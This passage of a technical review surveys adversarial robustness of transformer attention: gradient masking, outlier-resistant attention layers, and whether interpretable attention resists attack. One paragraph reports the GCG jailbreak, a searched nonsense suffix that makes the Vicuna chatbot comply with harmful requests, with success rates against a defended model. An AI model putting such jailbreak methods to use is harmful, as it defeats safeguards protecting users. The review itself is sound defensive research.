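Weak attacks are especially misleading when attention is one-hot, because the softmax slope also multiplies the gradient that reaches the attacker through the scores. Suppose a token attends to two others with scores of 3 and 0, which gives a softmax slope of 0.090. Doubling $W_Q$ doubles the scores and reduces the slope to 0.005, so JaSMin's first version would reward the change. But any perturbation of the tokens that ties the original scores also ties the doubled ones, so the attacker needs the same perturbation as before and has to find it with a softmax slope 18 times smaller.

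Gradient masking can occur even in transformers trained without a penalty. Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found that softmax in the attention blocks can produce numbers too small for the computer to represent, which masks gradients and weakens PGD and other well-known attacks. They designed an attack called Adaptive Attention Scaling to overcome this, but none of the papers on SpecFormer, JaSMin and ART reports using it or any other adaptive attack.

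JaSMin's results do not show the usual signs of gradient masking. Accuracy falls from FGSM to PGD to AutoAttack, as it should, and AutoAttack includes a gradient-free search. Yudin and colleagues also found that the gradients of the query, key and value matrices didn't vanish during training with $k=10$. They didn't report this check for $k=0$, the version that favours one-hot rows. They also kept the number of attack steps fixed, so they didn't test whether more steps make an attack more successful, a standard check listed in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021).

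*SOAR* (2020), an earlier training penalty, shows how much accuracy under PGD can overstate robustness. It penalises a second-order estimate of the damage an attack can do. One variant, which started its search for the worst perturbation at zero, kept 89.2% accuracy under PGD but only 2.9% under perturbations made for a different model. On average, only 1,043 of the 3,072 entries in that variant's input gradient were non-zero. Starting the search from a one-step PGD perturbation instead raised the average to 3,069.

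## Attention that limits the influence of any one token

Even with training penalties, each attention output is still a weighted mean of the values, so one sufficiently extreme value can pull it far from the others. Several attention designs instead use statistical estimates of the centre that resist such outliers. These designs are better suited to attacks that badly corrupt a few tokens, such as a patch or a word swap, than to attacks that change every pixel slightly.

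### How one value drags a mean

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, start from the fact that the attention output $\sum_j a_jv_j$ is the vector $z$ that minimises

$$\sum_j a_j\|v_j-z\|^2 .$$

Squaring the distances gives distant values disproportionate influence. If four tokens have equal weights and the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, the mean is 25.75, which is far from all of them. Changing the last value to 1000 raises the mean to 250.75.

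The Huber loss replaces the square with a function that grows only linearly beyond a threshold $\delta$:

$$\rho(r)=\begin{cases} r^2/2 & r\le\delta\\ \delta\,(r-\delta/2) & r>\delta .\end{cases}$$

Its slope never exceeds $\delta$, so every value beyond the threshold pulls on the estimate with the same strength, however far away it is. With $\delta=1$, the fourth value pulls the estimate up with strength 1, and the other three pull it down with a combined strength of $3z-3$. These balance at $z=1.33$, whether the fourth value is 100 or 1000. Statisticians call this property bounded influence.

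The protection disappears if the bad token holds more than half of the attention. Suppose the token at 100 has 60% of the weight and the other three share the rest. The mean is then 60.4, but the Huber estimate is 99.3, because the estimate now treats the three good values as the outliers. An attack that draws most of a token's attention to a patch, as Lovisotto and colleagues tried to do, could therefore do more damage to a Huber estimate than to a mean. (Tied L2 attention rules this case out, since no token can give another more than half of its attention.)

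### ProTransformer: reweighting the values

Hou and colleagues keep the attention weights of a trained model and change only how it combines the values. Their layer starts from the ordinary output $z^{(0)}=\sum_ja_jv_j$, measures the distance $r_j=\|v_j-z^{(k)}\|$ of every value from the current estimate, and averages again with adjusted weights:

$$z^{(k+1)}=\frac{\sum_j a_jw_jv_j}{\sum_j a_jw_j},\qquad w_j=\min(1,\delta/r_j)\ \text{ for the Huber loss.}$$

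Each step provably does not increase the total loss, and the default is three steps. The layer needs no retraining, but it adds computation to every prediction.

In the example with 100, three steps take the estimate from 25.75 to 10.9, 4.5 and then 2.2, which is close to the Huber estimate but has not reached it. If the last value is 1000, the estimate is still 13.2 after three steps. Each step here cuts the outlier's effect to roughly a third, but after any fixed number of steps the effect still grows in proportion to the outlier. The layer as implemented therefore reduces a token's influence without bounding it.

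A second loss, the minimax concave penalty (MCP), becomes flat beyond a threshold $\gamma$. Its weights are proportional to $\max(1/r_j-1/\gamma,\,0)$, so a value further than $\gamma$ from the estimate gets zero weight. With $\gamma=4$ and the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 10, one step moves the estimate from 3.25 to 1.01. But if the last value is 100, the starting mean is more than 4 away from all four values, so every weight is zero. The published code then returns zero and starts again from there.

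Such extreme values are unlikely in a real transformer, because normalisation limits the size of the tokens. When Hou and colleagues attacked BERT on film reviews, the average squared distance between the changed tokens' values and the clean output was between 6.2 and 8.1 in every layer, or a distance of about 2.5 to 2.8. With the default $\gamma=4$, the layer would therefore reduce a typical changed token's influence without removing it.

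The table shows accuracy on AG's News, where the task is to sort news articles into four topics. PWWS, like TextFooler, swaps words for synonyms. The adversarially trained models learned from examples generated by the same attack later used to test them.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 43.1 |
| With Huber weights | 94.2 | 24.2 | 43.7 | 48.4 |
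| With MCP weights | 93.2 | 39.2 | 48.3 | 56.2 |
| Adversarially trained BERT | 94.1 | 42.1 | 56.1 | 62.6 |
| Adversarially trained, with MCP weights | 94.0 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 68.8 |

With MCP weights, a defence that needs no training performs nearly as well as adversarial training against TextFooler, and combining it with adversarial training works better than either alone. But MCP lowered clean accuracy too much in larger language models, so Hou and colleagues recommend the Huber loss or a mixture of Huber and MCP.

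They also tested Vicuna, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, against GCG, a gradient-guided search for a meaningless suffix that makes a chatbot comply with a harmful request. Suffixes made for the ordinary Vicuna succeeded 91.8% of the time against it and 21.8% of the time against the version with Huber weights and $\delta=0.3$. Most of this apparent protection disappeared when the search targeted the modified model itself. After 20 queries, the success rate was 78.6%, compared with 87.4% for the ordinary model.

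### Robust kernel density attention

The earlier design of Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, looks for unusual tokens by comparing them with one another, not with the output. It treats attention as a regression problem. Each key–value pair is a noisy observation of an unknown function, and attention estimates the function at the query $q$ by averaging the values of nearby keys:

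$$\hat f(q)=\frac{\sum_j v_j\,k(q-k_j)}{\sum_j k(q-k_j)},\qquad k(u)=e^{-\|u\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

If all keys have the same length and $\sigma^2=\sqrt{d_k}$, this is exactly softmax attention.

The denominator is proportional to an estimate of how densely the keys lie around $q$, made by placing a Gaussian bump on every key and averaging the bumps. This average minimises the sum of squared distances to the individual bumps, where the distance is between functions. Han and colleagues replace the square with the Huber loss, which gives each bump a weight $\omega_j$ that falls when the bump is far from the average. They compute one set of weights from the keys alone and another from keys and values together:

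$$y_i=\frac{\sum_j v_j\,\omega_j^{\text{joint}}\,k(q_i-k_j)}{\sum_j \omega_j^{\text{key}}\,k(q_i-k_j)} .$$

The weights depend on the average and the average on the weights, so an exact solution needs repeated updates. Han and colleagues run one.

Two Gaussian bumps of height 1 are never more than $\sqrt2$ apart, which limits how strongly this method can discount a token. If three of four tokens coincide and the fourth is very far away, the three are each 0.35 from the average and the fourth is 1.06 from it. With a Huber threshold of 0.5, the fourth token's share of the weight falls from 25% to 14%, and moving it further away does not reduce that share. The method does not shrink the token's value, so a token with an ordinary key and an enormous value can still move the output without limit.

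Han and colleagues offer two alternatives. The first, SPKDE, solves a small optimisation problem that moves weight from isolated tokens to crowded regions. The second, based on medians of means, draws several random subsets of the tokens, computes the key density at the query in each, and applies ordinary attention to the subset with the median density. The subsets were 80% as long as the text, so the chosen one will often still contain a given bad token.

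They trained small language models on Wikipedia articles, then replaced some words in the test text with "AAA". Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Perplexity | Clean text | With swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 34.3 | 74.6 |
| Kernel density, Huber | 32.3 | 55.7 |
| Kernel density, SPKDE | 32.2 | 55.0 |
| Median of means | 34.7 | 52.1 |

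(The paper also reports a loss of 4.53 for ordinary attention on the swapped text, which corresponds to a perplexity of 93, so either the loss or the reported perplexity is wrong.) The gains are large, but the test is close to the ideal case for the method. The replacement is always the same meaningless token, whereas a real attacker would choose words that blend in.

On images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, the mean corruption error fell only slightly, from 71.1 to between 68.3 and 69.1. Accuracy rose more on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, from 0.2% with ordinary attention to 8.3% with SPKDE. Most of that gain may come from an unusually weak baseline, because *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.2% for ordinary attention in a tiny ViT with almost the same clean accuracy.

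### Elliptical Attention: changing the distance

Nielsen, Teo and colleagues (2024), in *Elliptical Attention*, use the same regression view but don't look for outliers at all. They change the scores to

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i^\top Mk_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad M=\mathrm{diag}(m_1,\dots,m_{d_k}).$$

The number $m_l$ is meant to be small when the unknown function hardly varies along coordinate $l$. Then keys that differ from the query only in that coordinate still count as close, so the region around the query becomes an ellipsoid that contains more tokens. Averaging over more tokens reduces the effect of any one of them.

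The method estimates $m_l$ as the average absolute change in entry $l$ of the value vectors from one layer to the next, divided by the largest such average across entries. This takes a single pass and no learned parameters. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is noisy. The method also uses entry $l$ of the values to scale entry $l$ of the queries and keys, although separate learned matrices produce the values, queries and keys.

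They prove an upper bound on how far the output can move when the query changes, and this bound shrinks as the $m_l$ shrink. Since no $m_l$ exceeds 1, they conclude that the achievable error is lower than with ordinary attention. This conclusion holds only if both kinds of attention use the same queries and keys. Training can enlarge $W_Q$ to undo the scaling, just as it can undo a division by $d_k$. The bound also leaves out changes to the keys and values, through which a corrupted token affects other tokens' outputs.

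In the word-swap test, Elliptical Attention reached a perplexity of 52.6, about the same as median of means, and had the lowest perplexity on clean text, 32.0. The swaps affected 2.5% of the words, or roughly six in a 256-word passage.

### Outlying keys and outlying values

*ProTransformer* presents ordinary attention as an average with no protection against outliers. Racioppo (2026), in *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator*, derives nearly the opposite result, that softmax attention is one reweighting step of a robust estimator whose weights fall exponentially as a key moves away from the query. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different distances. Softmax discounts a token whose key doesn't match the query, but it doesn't discount a token with a matching key and an extreme value. An attacker who controls a token can aim for this combination.

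Govindarajan and colleagues limit the key instead of the value. They rescale every key to length 1 and leave the queries unchanged, so a token can't draw attention from many queries merely by having a long key. A patch can still draw that attention if its key points in the same direction as most queries. In the tiny ViT, this change raised clean accuracy from 72.6% to 73.4% and accuracy on ImageNet-A from 8.2% to 8.5%.

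Doubly stochastic attention imposes a stricter limit by making the attention each token receives, as well as the attention it gives, sum to one. Under the bound of Yudin and colleagues, the value factor $\|P\|$ is then at most 1. *Your Attention Matters* (2025) compared five attention functions in vision transformers on noisy and corrupted images, but not under adversarial attack. Doubly stochastic attention kept the largest share of its clean accuracy. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) also uses the Huber loss, but outside the attention layer, to group the image tokens of vision–language models so that noisy tokens shift the group centres less.

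### When every token moves a little

If an attack shifts all the values by the same small vector, the mean and the Huber estimate both shift by that vector. The attack makes no token stand out from the others, so the Huber estimate does not reduce its effect.

Discounting limits the damage from one extreme value, but it can make a layer more sensitive to small changes. Suppose two tokens have values −3 and 3 and equal attention. If their weights change to 0.499 and 0.501, the ordinary output moves from 0 to 0.006. After three MCP steps with $\gamma=4$, it moves to 0.51, about 85 times as far, because each step gives more weight to the value closer to the current output.

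Limiting the influence of any one token should therefore help little against attacks with a per-pixel limit. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet when each pixel can change by up to 1/255. The first four rows are for a tiny ViT and the last three for ViT-B.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, tiny ViT | 72.2 | 41.8 | 26.1 |
| Kernel density, Huber | 72.8 | 44.2 | – |
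| Median of means | 71.9 | 43.8 | – |
| Elliptical Attention | 72.4 | 45.0 | 27.5 |
| Ordinary attention, ViT-B | 90.7 | 30.2 | – |
| ProTransformer, Huber | 90.6 | 51.6 | – |
| ProTransformer, MCP | 88.6 | 65.6 | – |

The tiny models fit the expectation, with gains of 2 to 3 points under PGD and 1.4 points under AutoAttack for the one design that has an AutoAttack result. The ordinary model's accuracy is 16 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so this version of PGD was a weak test. The rows are not independent tests either, because most of the baseline figures in *Elliptical Attention* repeat those of Han and colleagues.

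ProTransformer's gains are far larger than the argument predicts. On CIFAR-10 the result depends on the loss:

| ViT-B on CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 98.7 | 34.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Huber, 3 steps, $\delta=9$ | 98.8 | 35.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| MCP, 3 steps, $\gamma=4$ | 95.8 | 65.2 | 12.7 | 6.5 |
| MCP, 8 steps, $\gamma=4$ | 91.4 | 76.2 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
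| Result in the main text | 98.4 | 77.4 | 48.1 | 33.4 |

Huber weights add almost nothing. The row in the main text takes the figure in each column from a different setting, so it doesn't describe any single model. A model that keeps 33.4% accuracy at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 91.4%, not 98.4%.

The attack may explain part of the MCP gains. Hou and colleagues ran seven steps of PGD with a step size of 2/255. At a limit of 1/255, every step moves each pixel to the edge of its allowed range, so PGD never tests the values in between. With six MCP steps, accuracy at that limit was 77.4% under PGD but 76.0% under FGSM, which takes only one step. A single-step attack doing more damage than PGD is a warning sign of gradient masking. MCP can plausibly mask gradients, since a value beyond the threshold has a weight of exactly zero, and a small change to the value leaves the weight at zero. AutoAttack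 would be a better test, but *ProTransformer* reports only FGSM and PGD on images.

The expectation could also be wrong because a change that starts out even across the pixels may not stay even. After several layers, some tokens may have moved much further than others, which would give the method outliers to discount. ProTransformer's text results also don't fit the idea that the method works best against a few bad tokens. With ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, MCP weights raised accuracy under TextFooler by 3 points when the attacker could change 10% of the words, and by 23 points when the limit was 40%. The gain at 10% was probably small because an attacker with few changes picks the words that matter most and replaces them with plausible synonyms, whose values need not be outliers.

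## Whether interpretable attention is more robust

Huber weights and medians change how an attention layer combines its values. Interpretable attention is meant to let a person read the weights, or the whole computation, as an explanation of the prediction. Some of its designers also expect it to be more robust, because a model whose attention stays on the relevant words or image regions should be hard to fool.

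The expectation that interpretable attention is more robust combines three separate claims. The first is that attention weights explain the prediction, meaning that the prediction depends mainly on the tokens with large weights. The second is that the explanation is stable, so a small change to the input barely changes the weights. The third is that the prediction itself is stable, which robust accuracy measures.

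A stable explanation doesn't guarantee a stable prediction. Suppose a token attends to two others with weights 0.6 and 0.4, their values are 1 and −1, and the classifier predicts "positive" whenever the output is above zero. The output is 0.2. An attacker can lower the first token's value from 1 to 0.6 without changing that token's key if the key matrix maps the change to zero. The weights stay the same, but the output falls to −0.04 and the prediction flips. The weights can also change without affecting the prediction. If both values are 1, swapping the weights leaves the output at 1.

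Fu and colleagues' PGD attack on DeiT-S came close to the first case, since most predictions failed while the averaged attention maps hardly changed.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions. Their main model processes a text with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that runs over the words in both directions and returns one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier uses it to make a prediction. They reasoned that if large weights mark the important words, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

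Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with the gradient of the output with respect to each word, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With a BiLSTM encoder, the average correlation was about 0.4 on two sets of film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it was between 0.65 and 0.69 on the same data. They suspect that the BiLSTM mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, so a large weight at one position also gives weight to other words.

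These gradients were computed with the attention weights held fixed, so they measure only a word's influence through the value vectors. Deleting a word and recording the change in output also captures its influence through the attention weights, but the results agreed with those weights no better than the gradients did.

Next they kept the text the same and changed the attention weights. In one negative film review the model attended strongly to the word "waste", yet randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two sets, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap, was often close to its maximum. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes. When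 the model predicted diabetes, moving its attention to other words usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

These findings count against using attention weights as explanations, but not against the models' robustness. If a model's output barely depends on its attention weights, an attacker gains little by redirecting them. The experiments don't prove that such models are safe, though, because random shuffles aren't worst cases and the search looked only for weights that barely change the output. The search also left the input, and therefore the values, unchanged.

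Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the part of the model that computes them and chosen new weights for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so many weightings will produce the same prediction. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if other explanations exist.

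In their first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. On news articles this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that such tasks can't settle the dispute, because the model can solve them without attention. On the diabetes task the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained one adversarial model per dataset to copy the original's predictions while attending elsewhere. This succeeded, though the attention usually moved less far than in Jain and Wallace's search. To see whether the new weights were equally meaningful, they gave them to a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation:

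| F1 score of the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learns itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights help the simple classifier most on three of the four tasks, so they carry information about which words matter. But a network can reach the same predictions with quite different attention, as the adversarial models do. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention may give a plausible explanation, but that anyone who wants the one true account of the model's reasoning should be cautious.

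Both papers studied a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, not a transformer with dozens of layers. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), the critique also prompted new designs, including sparse weights, guided training and word-level training objectives.

### Adversarial training of the attention weights

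Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, apply adversarial training to the attention scores instead of the input. If $s$ is the vector of scores for a text and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$, they train on both the original scores and

$$s' = s+\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

This method is called Attention AT. A second version, Attention iAT, builds the perturbation from the differences between each word's score and the others', which is meant to sharpen the contrast between words. Both use BiLSTM models like those of Jain and Wallace.

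The table gives scores on unperturbed text and the correlation between attention weights and gradients. The last two columns are for bAbI task 2, a set of simple questions that each require two facts from a short story.

| Training | SST, F1 (%) | SST, correlation | IMDb, F1 (%) | IMDb, correlation | bAbI 2, accuracy (%) | bAbI 2, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 0.65 | 88.8 | 0.79 | 45.1 | 0.46 |
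| Adversarial, on word vectors | 79.6 | 0.65 | 89.7 | 0.84 | 79.5 | 0.66 |
| Random noise on scores | 81.9 | 0.53 | 89.8 | 0.63 | 80.6 | 0.58 |
| Attention AT | 81.7 | 0.85 | 90.0 | 0.82 | 82.3 | 0.63 |
| Attention iAT | 82.2 | 0.88 | 90.2 | 0.86 | 85.4 | 0.71 |

Random noise produces most of the accuracy gain, so much of that gain probably comes from regularisation in general. But on the film reviews, random noise lowers the correlation with gradients, while the adversarial versions raise it. This supports the claim that the trained weights explain predictions better, if gradients are a fair standard.

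Kitada and Iyatomi report no attacks on their trained models. They base their claim of robustness on validation performance, which stayed almost constant when they increased $\epsilon$ during training but fell when they perturbed the word vectors instead. Even a model that resisted every perturbation of its attention scores could remain vulnerable, because an attacker who changes a word also changes its value vector.

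### SEAT: stable weights and stable predictions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, replace a trained model's attention weights $w$ with new ones, $\tilde w$, that must meet three conditions:

- The predictions with $\tilde w$ are close to those with $w$.
- The $k$ most heavily weighted words under $\tilde w$ largely overlap with those under $w$.
- Adding any small vector $\delta$ to $\tilde w$ changes the prediction only slightly.

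The training loss has one term for each condition, and PGD finds the worst $\delta$. The last condition perturbs the weights while the values stay fixed, so it does not test the value route. The overlap condition assumes that the original attention was a good explanation, which is the point in dispute.

Unlike Kitada and Iyatomi, Hu and colleagues measured how predictions respond to changed inputs. They added slight Gaussian noise to one word's vector, or replaced one random word with its closest synonym. For each perturbation, they recorded the change in the prediction and the JSD between the attention weights before and after. The results below are for BERT on SST, where SEAT's F1 score was 0.907 and ordinary attention's was 0.912.

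| Training | Attention change, noise | Prediction change, noise | Attention change, synonym | Prediction change, synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.005 | 2.605 | 0.315 | 3.655 |
| Adversarial, on word vectors | 0.267 | 0.055 | 0.175 | 0.065 |
| Attention AT | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.006 | 0.157 |
| Attention iAT | 0.129 | 0.200 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| SEAT | 0.0000003 | 0.036 | 0.000002 | 0.028 |

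(The paper calls the prediction change a total variation distance, which can't exceed 1 under the usual definition. The scale is therefore unclear, and only comparisons within the table are safe.)

The first two columns show that a model can have stable explanations without stable predictions, and vice versa. Ordinary attention and Attention AT have equally stable weights under noise, but ordinary attention's predictions change 17 times as much. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training on word vectors makes predictions 47 times more stable but attention weights 53 times less stable. A user who judged these models by the stability of their attention weights would therefore reject one with very stable predictions.

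SEAT does well on both measures. In an ablation with a noise radius ten times as large, the prediction change was 2.617 for ordinary attention, 0.157 with only the overlap term added to the loss, 0.056 with only the stability term, and 0.028 with both. Predictions were therefore much steadier when the original top words were kept, even without the stability term. The reason is unclear, since the overlap term only ties the new attention weights to the old ones, which went with unstable predictions. Retraining itself may have had a regularising effect.

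SEAT's tiny attention changes also make it unclear what its weights explain. On an emotion-recognition dataset, one synonym swap changed ordinary attention by a JSD of 0.628, so nearly all the weight moved to other words. SEAT's weights hardly changed, so unless $k$ is large, SEAT can't share its top $k$ words with ordinary attention both before and after the swap. Attention that ignored the input completely would be perfectly stable, so stability by itself isn't evidence of a good explanation.

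The tests of SEAT used random noise and randomly chosen synonyms, not changes selected for their effect on the model. The results therefore show that its predictions are stable under small random changes, without testing adversarial robustness.

### Smoothed attention for faithful vision transformers

The same six researchers later turned to images in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They call a ViT faithful if, for every input change of size up to $R$, the $k$ most important patches stay largely the same and the distribution of predictions stays nearly the same. They require both because neither is enough on its own. Their example is the vectors (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 2), which rank the patches identically but can lead to different predictions because their magnitudes differ.

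Their method, denoised diffusion smoothing, leaves the transformer unchanged. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a network trained to reconstruct images from noisy versions) and passes the result to the ViT. Averaging over repeated runs extends randomised smoothing from predictions to attention maps. Any gain in robustness therefore comes from the smoothing, which stabilises both the map and the prediction, so it isn't evidence that a readable map makes the prediction more robust.

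Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the main experiments, attacking images with ten steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255. One test used the attention-based map to separate the object from its background in 4,276 images and compared the result with hand-drawn outlines. Another deleted between 10% and 90% of the pixels in 4,000 ImageNet images, in order of importance, and measured how accurately the model classified what was left. The results broadly agreed with the original findings that smoothing made the maps more reliable under attack and classification more robust.

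The second test does measure predictions, but its score averages accuracy over images with many missing pixels, so it isn't comparable with the robust accuracy of other defences. Kurek and colleagues also describe attacking the image before applying the smoothing, which suggests that PGD didn't take the denoiser into account, as an adaptive attack would have to. They averaged only two noisy copies per image in these tests, while a certificate from randomised smoothing takes thousands.

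The theory also needed repairs. According to one theorem, the predicted class can't change if the divergence between the two prediction distributions is at most a certain limit. Kurek and colleagues found a counterexample, and their corrected version requires the divergence to be strictly below the limit, because the top two classes can tie at the limit itself. They judged another proof insufficient because it relies on a condition called "utility robustness" that the paper never defines. They also object that the definition of faithfulness covers only stability, so a model that returned the same map and class for every image would satisfy it perfectly.

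### CRATE: attention derived from an objective

CRATE makes the computation interpretable as well as the weights. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) starts from the explicit goal that token vectors should lie close to a few learned low-dimensional subspaces, stay spread out overall, and have few non-zero entries. Each layer is an approximate optimisation step towards this goal, in which attention first compresses the tokens towards the subspaces and a second step then makes them sparse. Each attention head uses one matrix in place of the separate query, key and value matrices, so its scores measure how similar two tokens are within one subspace.

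With this derivation, researchers can measure whether each layer makes the tokens more compressed and sparser. A longer paper, also titled *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), reports that CRATE's internal representations have clearer meanings than those of ordinary transformers. The experiments' stated aims cover performance on ImageNet and other large datasets, layer-by-layer analysis and interpretability, but not resistance to attack, so CRATE has no robust accuracy figure to compare with those of the other designs.

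The mathematics gives no reason to expect a bounded slope either. CRATE still applies softmax to dot products, and using one matrix for the queries, keys and values doesn't limit their sensitivity. The earlier example with tokens at 0, 10 and −10 already shares one matrix in this way, and its slope is 67. Furuya and colleagues also derive attention from an optimisation step, but they add a limit on the step size, which a readable objective doesn't impose by itself, so that the layer can't amplify a change in the attending token.

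### Entropy and the stability of attention maps

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* argues that softmax itself limits how stable an attention map can be. The argument uses the entropy of the attention weights, $-\sum_j a_j\log a_j$, which is 0 when one token has all the weight and $\log N$ when $N$ tokens share it equally. The higher the minimum entropy a layer can produce, the closer all its possible attention patterns are to uniform, and the less an attacker can change them.

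With two tokens and no minimum entropy, an attacker might move the attention weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a Euclidean distance of 1.41. If the entropy must be at least 0.673, close to the maximum of 0.693, neither weight can exceed 0.6. The largest possible move is then from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), a distance of 0.28.

The paper combines this with an earlier lower bound on entropy that falls exponentially as the norm of $W_KW_Q^\top$ grows. Training with a large learning rate increases this norm, which allows sharper attention and larger changes to the attention map, so explanations based on the map can become less stable. It also steers training towards solutions where the model's input gradients vary less, which stabilises explanations based on gradients.

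This entropy argument concerns how far attention weights can move, not how large a perturbation is needed to move them. A nearly one-hot row has the lowest entropy and the most room to change, but its softmax slope is almost zero, so low entropy allows instability but does not guarantee it.

The experiments used a ViT-B and a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on Imagenette. For an explanation $e(x)$ and log-probabilities $\ell(x)$, the attack looks for a small change from $x$ to $x'$ that maximises

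$$\left\|\frac{e(x)}{\|e(x)\|}-\frac{e(x')}{\|e(x')\|}\right\|-\gamma\,\|\ell(x)-\ell(x')\| .$$

The first term can't exceed 2. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, penalises changes to the prediction, so the attack is designed to change the explanation while keeping the prediction the same. These results therefore concern the robustness of explanations, not of predictions.

The recommended large learning rates reduced the average sensitivity of gradient-based explanations from 0.61 to 0.10 in ResNet-50 and from 0.11 to 0.07 in the ViT. Clean accuracy rose by six points in both models. Softmax attention did not show the same benefit. In the ViT's first attention layer, the maps furthest from uniform were the most sensitive, as expected from the argument.

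The researchers then replaced softmax with kernel-based attention. It applies a simple function to every entry of the queries and keys, then uses the dot products of the results as weights without dividing by their sum. With GELU as the function, larger learning rates made attention maps more robust again. This supports the view that normalisation was the obstacle, but the result depended strongly on the function. Large learning rates also made training less stable and could cause attention to collapse. They present kernel-based attention as a test of their explanation, not a finished solution, and it can't reuse the weights of pretrained softmax models.

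Readability and stability are in tension in attention maps. A nearly uniform map is stable but explains almost nothing, whereas a map that is easy to read has low entropy because it picks out only a few patches. Sharper focus also came with greater fragility in differential attention.

### Robust heads that look at blank regions

Adversarially trained models offer a more direct test because they resist attacks to some degree. If interpretable attention improved robustness, their attention should rest on meaningful parts of the image. Several earlier studies found that adversarial fine-tuning makes models easier to interpret, but Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, found the opposite in the attention heads that matter most for robustness.

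They examined CLIP and two adversarially fine-tuned versions of its image encoder, FARE and TeCoA. To locate the source of the robustness, they replaced CLIP's modules with FARE's one after another, starting at the input, and attacked each hybrid with perturbations of up to 4/255. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, replacing only the patch embedding raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention layer as well raised it to 80.7%, and replacing later layers added little.

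In the first block, ordinary CLIP's class token attends to the outlines and textures of objects, while FARE's class token attends to white areas, which are often in the background. The output of FARE's attention layer has also become almost independent of the image. The average cosine similarity between the layer's outputs for two randomly chosen photographs was 0.37 in CLIP, 0.98 in TeCoA and 0.985 in FARE. For a photograph and a plain white image, FARE's similarity was still 0.948.

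Nie and colleagues then estimated each head's contribution with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a head over different combinations of the others. The heads that contributed most to FARE's robustness concentrated on pure white regions. The few heads that reduced robustness had more diffuse attention, closer to the meaningful patterns of ordinary CLIP. Nie and colleagues suggest that a small perturbation has little relative effect on a white region. White pixels are also at the maximum value of 255, so an attacker can only darken them.

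One version of their own defence takes this to an extreme by replacing the output of CLIP's first attention layer with a constant, 1.2 times the output of FARE's layer for a white image. The weights in that layer then have no influence on the prediction, so they can't be used to explain it. Combined with a filter that removes fine detail from the image, this replacement raised CLIP's average accuracy under AutoAttack on 16 datasets from 0% to 55.6%, compared with 52.8% for FARE.

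However, the robust accuracies are probably too high. At 4/255, FARE loses only 3.4 points from its average clean accuracy of 56.2%, while the adversarially trained DeiT-S of Bai and colleagues lost 31 points on ImageNet at the same limit. The version of the defence that takes its constant from CLIP itself had an accuracy of 39.2% under ordinary PGD but 48.4% under AutoAttack's version, which is supposed to be stronger. Both results suggest that the attacks were too weak. The similarity measurements don't depend on the attacks, but the Shapley values do, so the ranking of the heads needs to be confirmed with stronger attacks. The ranking also covers only the first block, and deeper heads in the same models may still attend to meaningful parts of the image.

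## What robustness costs in clean accuracy and computation

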